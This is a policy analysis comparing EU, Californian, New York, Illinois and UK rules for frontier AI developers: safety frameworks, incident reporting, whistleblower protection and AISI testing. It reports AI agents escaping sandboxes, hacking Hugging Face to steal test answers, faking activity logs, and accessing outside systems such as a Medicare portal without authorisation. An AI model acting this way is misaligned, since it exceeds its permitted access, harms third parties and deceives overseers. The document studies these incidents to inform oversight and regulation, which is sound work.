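Meta declined to sign any part of the EU's code of practice, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The company argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list of signatories either. Companies can still sign, because the Commission set no deadline.

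Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55. A non-signatory must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and access to their models, because officials will know less about how they work.

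The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, though by not signing they gain the freedom to dispute particular measures. CSIS reports that industry complained the Code's provisions on outside evaluators exceeded the Act. A non-signatory could leave those out and defend the omission. In the first year, signatories benefited from the AI Office's promise to treat those that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That promise expired on 2 August 2026.

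### Publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 also requires a safety framework, but the developer has much more freedom over what to put in it. According to the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the document. It has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including:

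- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies and how it reviews them before a release;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights; and
- the risks from its own internal use of models.

These subjects overlap heavily with the EU's, but a developer can satisfy SB 53 by describing an approach that the AI Office would reject as too weak. Suppose a company's framework commits it to "consider" the results of biological tests before releasing a model. The company would comply with its framework even if it considered alarming results and released the model anyway. The EU Code would require it to decide whether the risk was acceptable, justify that decision and add safeguards if the risk was unacceptable.

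Most of SB 53 concerns disclosure, reporting and transparency, which is how the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it. But the law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which turns a company's promises into legal duties. The drawback is that precise promises become riskier to make. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise never to release a model above a certain test score than a promise to use "appropriate safeguards", because the company can argue about what is appropriate.

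Companies can also build exceptions into their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 does not forbid such exceptions. It also allows a developer to weaken its framework later, provided the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A signatory to the EU Code has five business days to give the AI Office an updated framework, with a log of what changed and why.

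SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can include this information in a system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that leading companies already tended to publish.

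The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition matters because the public cannot repeat most of the tests.

SB 53 doesn't prohibit a developer from releasing a model that it has honestly reported to be dangerous, unless the developer's own framework rules out the release. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, but it did not make due care a legal duty.

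New York and Illinois have much the same rules. CSIS finds that both require developers to publish a framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. Illinois also requires developers to use outside evaluators, which is optional in New York and California.

### Promises in Britain

Britain's nearest equivalent to these duties is the set of voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, including a promise to publish safety frameworks. The UK Government once presented these as a first step, writing in its response to a consultation on AI cyber security that its planned law would "build on the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul. The same response introduced a voluntary code of practice on securing AI systems.

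Most of the leading American companies have at least published a framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the EU Code with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but listed none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Of those three, Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, and the Future of Life Institute dates its actual framework to 20 August.

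Publishing a framework is also the easiest promise to keep. CSIS cites a tracker in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded companies on how well they had honoured the Seoul commitments, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. CSIS also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Both organisations campaign for stronger safety measures and chose their own criteria, so the exact grades deserve some caution. The finding about testing is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the companies themselves reported.

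Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to hold a company to a voluntary promise. Google made the model available to the public in late March 2025 but published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The Seoul commitments included transparency but set no deadline for it, so both sides could claim to be right, and there was no regulator to rule on the dispute.

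SB 53 would have settled the dispute over whether experimental releases need a report, for any model it covered. It requires a large frontier developer to publish its report by the time it makes the model available to others, with no exception for releases the company labels experimental.

### What one new model would need

Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it worldwide in February 2027, after New York's law takes effect. The table leaves out incident reports and assumes the company follows the EU Code.

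| Place | Before release | At release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission; give the AI Office a safety framework; test the model during training; complete a full risk assessment and find the risks acceptable | Give the AI Office a model report; have the technical documentation, information for businesses and copyright policy ready; publish a training-data summary | Monitor the model, reassess its risks and review the framework every year |
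| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a report summarising the risk assessments | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use; review the framework every year |
| New York | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
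| UK | No legal duty specific to frontier models | No legal duty specific to frontier models | No legal duty specific to frontier models |

The EU requires the most work, but the company would not have to do it five times. It could use the same biological tests for its EU model report and its Californian summary. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found companies' published frameworks had a lot in common with the EU Code, so companies should already be familiar with much of the process.

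Developers give EU officials detailed documents on their test results, which the public may never see. In California, they publish a shorter report, and the state government receives little else before a release. Outside researchers can use the public report to compare companies and point out missing tests, but an official with the unredacted EU report is better placed to judge whether the tests were any good.

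Britain benefits from California's approach without having passed a law of its own, because companies publish their reports online. But those reports cover catastrophic risks as California defines them. If British ministers want to know about another risk, such as large-scale manipulation, they have to ask the company, which is not obliged to answer.

### When the duties begin

Most duties under the AI Act depend on whether a company has placed a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly to include uploading the weights for download, building the model into an app or chatbot, and copying it onto a customer's computers.

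The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout the model's life cycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, the life cycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities, so a company cannot leave all its safety work until training is over. The life cycle also includes whatever the same company later does to the model, including fine-tuning and updates.

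Suppose a company estimates on 1 February 2027 that a planned model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 February. Under the Code, it then has four weeks, until 15 March, to confirm its framework, even if it won't release the model until December. While training continues, it runs lighter evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time the training compute doubles. It completes the full risk assessment before release. If a company plans to release a model very soon after notifying the Commission, it must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the release.

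The Act gives this approach less support than the guidelines might suggest. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that it had no Article 55 duties during training. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and Article 52 requires notification once a company knows that a model will cross the threshold. Neither provision would make much sense if the Act did not apply to models until their release.

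The Commission's reading is therefore more convincing, although only the Court of Justice can settle the question. A company that plans an EU release gains little from disputing that reading, because it will need a full assessment by release day anyway and cannot later run the tests it skipped halfway through training.

The broad concept of a life cycle also helps companies with models released before August 2025, because the guidelines apply the grace period to all of it. A company could apparently keep training such a model and release improved versions during 2026 without losing the extra time, as long as it didn't start a new pre-training run. The grace period may therefore cover some models that are more capable than their original release date suggests.

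California's duty to have a framework can also begin during training, because a company counts as a frontier developer from the start of a large enough training run. The transparency report is due later, when the company deploys the model by making it available to someone else to use, modify or copy. A limited release to selected customers counts as deployment, but giving the model to an outside body such as AISI mainly for evaluation does not.

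### Models that a company never releases

As the Hugging Face attack showed, a model can cause harm before it has any customers. Developers also use their newest models for their own coding and research, so the world's most capable model at a given time may be unavailable to outsiders.

Under EU law, a company's duties for such a model depend largely on what it does with the model and where. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A social network that used an unreleased model to decide which European accounts to suspend would be covered.

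A company that uses a model only for research in San Francisco seems to fall outside the Act, because it has not supplied anything in the EU. The answer is less clear if the company builds the model into a research tool for its engineers in Dublin. The European Commission (2024) explained that purely internal use can be exempt if, among other conditions, the model does not have systemic risk. This follows recital 97, in the Act's introductory text, which states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

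On that view, the company would have to comply for the Dublin tool. But a recital can only help interpret the law and cannot create a duty by itself. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company could reasonably argue that letting its own staff use a tool doesn't count as supplying it to anyone. The 2025 guidelines don't resolve this, because their example of internal use covers only essential services and people's rights.

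Companies sometimes keep an internal version of a released model without its safety restrictions. The Commission's idea of a life cycle should cover that version if it comes from the same pre-training run, because different stages of development do not count as different models. The Code also requires signatories to take account of the models they are developing and using when they write their frameworks, so they cannot limit those frameworks to the versions they sell. However, the Code is only a way of complying with the Act, so it cannot create legal duties for a model that the Act does not cover.

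California's rules are clearer. A large frontier developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and it must follow that process. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An unreleased model needs no transparency report, so state officials might know about a powerful model that the public doesn't.

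SB 53 doesn't specify any tests for internal models, so the quality of the summaries developers send the state will depend on their own assessments. A developer with a minimal framework can submit a summary with little substance. New York's law should work in much the same way from January 2027.

California's revenue threshold leaves a larger gap, because a frontier developer with no sales doesn't need a framework or internal-use summaries. It must still report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that develops extremely powerful AI in private before selling anything could therefore have the fewest duties when outsiders know least about its work.

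In Britain, no frontier AI rule applies to internal use, so AISI can examine an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

None of these laws requires the waiting period Amodei proposed before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. The EU Code comes closest, since a signatory must not continue using a model whose risks it has found unacceptable, but the company itself decides whether they are.

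## What must be reported after an incident, and how fast?

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But the American definitions leave out most incidents so far. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a California official concluded that the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, whereas the EU Code probably did require a report. Britain's cyber security bill sets a 24-hour deadline, but mainly for the organisations whose services an incident disrupts, not for the developer of the model that caused it.

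### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

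The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Under these definitions, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an American company's best model, the company would not have to tell California unless somebody was hurt. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it has several conditions of its own.

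New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article from the think tank LawAI. Earlier bills were broader. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 both covered the theft of a model's weights and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Neither required an injury, but the event had to show an increased risk of critical harm.

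The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

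Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the EU's definition of a serious incident has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot's advice led one person to take a fatal dose of a drug, that could be a serious incident in the EU, but it would fall far below California's threshold.

The Code of Practice adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights elsewhere. The Act's definition doesn't mention such breaches separately, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the listed harms. A signatory would find that harder to argue because it has agreed to the Code's reporting schedule.

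### Deadlines and contents

Under the Code, a company's time to report starts when it becomes aware that its model was involved. It has two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms in the Act's definition. A reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

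A cyberattack has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, possibly because officials may still be able to limit an attack that is under way, while it can take longer to find out whether a model contributed to a death. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The table includes the UK bill for comparison, although it was not yet law on 4 December 2026.

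| Regime | Recipient | Deadline | What the report must contain | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and the causes | No publication required |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Anonymised yearly summary |
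| New York, from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Same four items as California | Yearly report on AI safety |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Reports are confidential |
| UK bill | Sector regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | First notice in 24 hours; full report in 72 hours | Basic facts first, then details of the incident and its impact | Some companies must tell affected customers |

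When the deadline starts matters as much as its length. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the statutory text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, but the text also provides a second starting point. The bill's sponsor says in the Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has happened. A company therefore can't delay its report by leaving an internal investigation unfinished.

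New York copied California's short list of what a report must contain (reproduced by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management). A developer could satisfy it in a few paragraphs. The EU Code requires an account of how the incident unfolded and an analysis of its causes, so its reports should be much more useful for preventing a repeat.

The Illinois Senate Democrats explain that the state requires developers to report to two bodies. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirements for disclosures to the state and whistleblower protection begin in January 2027, and those for safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

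Californians will learn very little about individual incidents because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state can share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the incidents each year without identifying the companies. Its first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it could contain very little if few events qualify as incidents.

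### The Hugging Face attack in California

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company's investigators traced earlier actions back to 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI attributed it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

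OpenAI is very likely a frontier developer under SB 53, since outside estimates put GPT-4.5's training compute above the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But it has to report the attack only if a model involved also exceeded that threshold. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased research model that OpenAI considered more capable. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either. The law covers incidents during internal use, so it applies even to an unreleased model.

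Nobody died or suffered a reported injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining category. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, divided it into three questions: whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, whether they did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and whether the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. They found each answer uncertain and thought the last condition was the hardest to meet.

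The evidence of deception grew stronger in late August, when METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving a developer than taking a forbidden route to an answer does.

The exclusion in California's AI law covers deception during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and had not planned for its agents to attack a real company, so the exclusion probably didn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is too broad in claiming that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

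It is unclear whether the incident involved a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law's definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents had done both. A company could still argue that stealing the answers to a test falls far short of causing mass injury or $1 billion in damage. That argument is plausible, but the developer first judges it in private and has an obvious interest in concluding that it has nothing to report.

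California's officials accepted the narrower reading. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. METR published its findings on the logs more than two weeks later. If the attack had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, counting from 20 July. The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because nobody was in imminent physical danger.

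There is no public record of OpenAI filing a report under SB 53. According to KQED, the company told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. That could mean anything from a phone call to a detailed account. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to reveal it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

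### The same attack under the other rules

The EU's rules probably covered at least one of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public and very likely exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Switching off its safety filters for an internal test didn't take it outside the Act, under the Commission's broad view of a model's life cycle.

The unreleased research model is harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that it never placed that model on the EU market, unless the model came from the same pre-training run as one it had released. The classification matters because, according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI later said the research model was mainly responsible for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement should still have been enough to require a report, since the Code covers incidents to which a model contributed indirectly.

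It is doubtful that the attack was a serious incident under the Act itself. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it reported no impact on other customers' models or data. That is hard to describe as serious harm to property, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like an electricity grid. But the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and the agents had used stolen credentials and run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Since OpenAI had signed the Code, it should probably have reported the attack to the AI Office by 25 July.

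It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI did so. The AI Office could not yet fine companies in July for missing a deadline.

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's law had taken effect. If New York's had, and the attack had met the definition, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it, though the deadline could have been earlier if OpenAI had grounds for a reasonable belief before 20 July. Illinois's 72 hours would also have ended on 23 July. Both states would have faced the same dispute as California over deception and catastrophic risk.

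| Regime | Were the models covered? | Was the attack reportable? | Deadline, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | GPT-5.6 Sol very likely; the research model less clearly | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| California | Only if above 10^26 FLOP | Disputed; officials said no | 4 August |
| New York | Only if above 10^26 FLOP; law not in force | Disputed | 23 July, if the law had applied |
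| Illinois | Similar test to New York's; law not in force | Disputed | 23 July, if the law had applied |
| UK | No frontier model law | Not by OpenAI | None |

The dispute about disclosure continued after OpenAI's July announcement. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, claiming that its poor safeguards had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by then but had told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these incidents involved successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, described its investigation as extensive and transparent and said that every major AI lab faced the same problem.

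### Britain's 24-hour duty

Under the UK's existing cyber security regulations, a company has up to 72 hours to report a serious incident. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a full report within 72 hours. This duty would apply to the organisations the bill regulates directly, such as energy companies and data centres. Ministers would set the duties of critical suppliers in regulations.

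The British bill differs from the American laws mainly in who has to report. If an AI agent shut down a British water company's computers, the water company would have 24 hours to tell its regulator. The company that trained the agent would not have to report under the bill unless the scheme covered it for another reason. The regulator would learn about the damage quickly, but might not learn that the agent had behaved similarly in testing a month earlier.

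Some developers, such as Google and Microsoft, could be in the scheme because they also run search engines and cloud computing services. If one of their models disrupted its own company's cloud service in Britain, the company might have to report the disruption, just as it would after a power cut. It is less certain whether a chatbot could count as a digital service, a question Baroness Kidron had asked.

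A regulator would probably have to designate a company that sells only AI models as a critical supplier before the regulations could require it to report incidents. If the company's agent balanced the electricity grid, for example, the company could then have to report failures that threatened the supply. The regulations would be much less likely to cover an attack by the company's test agents on a software company abroad.

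OpenAI would therefore have had no duty under the bill to report July's attack. Hugging Face might conceivably have had one if its hosting business counted as a cloud computing service. But the attack would also have needed to have a significant impact in Britain, which seems unlikely because the agents accessed only five datasets. The bill's separate AI clause could let ministers seek information from OpenAI after a loss of control, but it wouldn't require the company to report the incident unprompted.

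### When nobody notices

An incident in Australia shows another weakness of deadlines. In June 2026 an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack about a week after it ended. California's complaint against OpenAI also mentions incidents involving Australian government websites.

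A 72-hour or 15-day deadline would have required the developer to inform Australia in June or early July only if it knew by then what its agent had done. Under the EU Code, the deadline would have started when the developer learned of its model's involvement, so a company that discovered the access in September could have met a five-day deadline and still reported the access three months after it happened. If the company had known since June, it would have missed every deadline in the table by weeks.

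The access would also have had to meet one of the definitions. Getting into a health portal without causing injury or massive damage would probably not be reportable in California. In the EU, it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach. If the agent had exposed patients' records, that might also have breached rules protecting fundamental rights.

Hugging Face's case was easier because the victim detected the attack and published what it knew. A company that monitors its agents badly may have nothing to report for months, which gives it an advantage over a company that looks for problems. Reporting deadlines therefore work best alongside a duty to monitor. The EU Code requires signatories to look for serious incidents, and California requires large developers to describe how they identify them.

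### Near misses and missing incidents

According to California's complaint, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training in September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. The failure to stop the run is useful information even if the agent did no damage, because an agent that can reach a chatbot might reach something more important next time.

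None of these regimes clearly requires developers to report a near miss on its own. Under the EU Code, a report on a serious incident should include relevant data about near misses. California's summaries of the risks from internal use might mention some, depending on what the developer chose to assess.

More serious cases than these fell outside the American definitions. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes Anthropic's July disclosure that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. A definition based on death, injury or enormous damage misses incidents of this kind.

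The high thresholds have a reasonable defence. Companies face cyber incidents constantly, and a small state office could be overwhelmed by reports of minor ones. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Broad reporting duties could also discourage companies from running difficult tests if they feared that each bad result would bring paperwork and unwelcome publicity.

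But the defence is weaker when a report needs only four short items. Arnold and Llerena suggest covering a wider range of incidents where reporting takes little work and keeping the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, perhaps in anonymised and aggregated form. They also argue that reporting should not depend on proof of deception or loss of control, since investigators may need the report to find out whether either occurred.

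A simple improvement would be to require a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. Engineers can usually confirm such access from activity records without deciding what the model intended. This trigger would have covered the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's three cases and, on Reuters' account, the German website incident. The other reporting categories would still be needed, because a model can also cause harm without breaking into a system, for example by explaining how to make a weapon.

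In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack well and would also cover some near misses, because the behaviour only has to be capable of causing a breach. However, the wording Engadget quotes does not expressly require companies to report what they find.

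In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed better reporting of serious incidents to government among the improvements California needed.

### Employees who raise concerns

When a company doesn't have to report something, outsiders may learn of it only from its employees. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

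SB 53's incident definition for whistleblowers is slightly broader than the one for companies. It includes theft of a model's weights that causes property damage, and it covers general-purpose models below 10^26 FLOP. But the law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility to this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

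Suppose a software engineer with no safety role finds signs that test agents have been reaching the internet for weeks. SB 53 doesn't specifically protect her if she warns the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reasonably believes that her employer is breaking the law, but dangerous conduct isn't always illegal. A colleague on the safety team would have stronger protection for the same warning if he had reasonable cause to think the information revealed a catastrophic risk.

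If a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the small penalties for retaliation and notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

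Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. It may help an employee's warning reach managers without requiring the company to report an incident to the state.

In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role, and the AI Office has an anonymous channel for their reports. The engineer would be in a better position there if she had reasonable grounds to believe her company was breaching the Act.

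British employment law protects workers who disclose a concern if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that the disclosure is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken the law. It is broader than SB 53 in that respect, and the danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people. An employee of a London lab could raise a concern with her employer and be protected, but Britain has no frontier AI regulator to investigate if the employer ignored her.

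## Who checks what developers say?

Developers run most of the safety tests on their own models, and outsiders have only limited ways to check the results. In Britain, AISI tests models if the developer agrees, while in the EU the AI Office can demand access. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. AISI has more testing experience than most governments can draw on, but in September 2026 it learned that its access also depended on the White House.

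| Checker | Main question | Access to the developer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | By agreement | UK taxpayers |
| US testing centre | Much the same, with a focus on national security | By agreement | US taxpayers |
| EU AI Office | Does the provider comply, and does the model pose a systemic risk? | By legal demand if necessary | EU budget |
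| Illinois auditors | Does the developer comply with its duties? | Through a compulsory audit from 2028 | Presumably the developer |

### AISI's remit and money

AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a Commons committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's researchers also study whether models try to evade human control and how well models can persuade people.

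In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 ministers moved it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026. Four days later, the Budget confirmed the sum, which is nearly two years of funding at the earlier rate. Another official body besides AISI will look into what AI agents do. The Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

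### What AISI's tests can show

The minister for AI told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). AISI has also published Inspect, a free software tool for running tests, which other governments' institutes and private evaluators now use.

AISI's most striking result came on 1 December 2026, from a test called Zero Energy. AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps had built a simulated network for a fictional research company, and AI models had to take over the administrator account in the research part of the network. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details or instructions on how to proceed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's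 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and that the models solved it the first time the institute used it. AISI gave the same task to three models, so it could compare them directly. Developers' own reports rarely allow such comparisons because each company chooses its own tests and conditions.

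The result does not show that these models could break into a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond to the attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier starting point than the designers had intended. But a larger budget or a human helper might have made the attacks more effective, so AISI described its findings as a lower limit on what the models could do. It disclosed the router mistake along with the result, as one would hope an independent tester would.

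AISI has also had a more serious accident. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test. The institute had run the test 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and disabling some of their safety filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, and AISI published an account a week later. Any outside tester that asks for a model without its safeguards takes on this risk, so it needs secure facilities as well as skilled researchers.

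### What AISI cannot compel

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only legislation could give it that power (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It also cannot make a company fix a weakness or delay a release, however alarming its findings.

The public often cannot tell which companies cooperate. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. This weakens a voluntary system, because a company that refuses a test may not even face embarrassment. AISI could name the companies that had given it access without revealing its findings.

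Parliament has also had trouble checking the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director on 7 September that MPs had asked in July to meet the institute but received no confirmation until that week. The date AISI then offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

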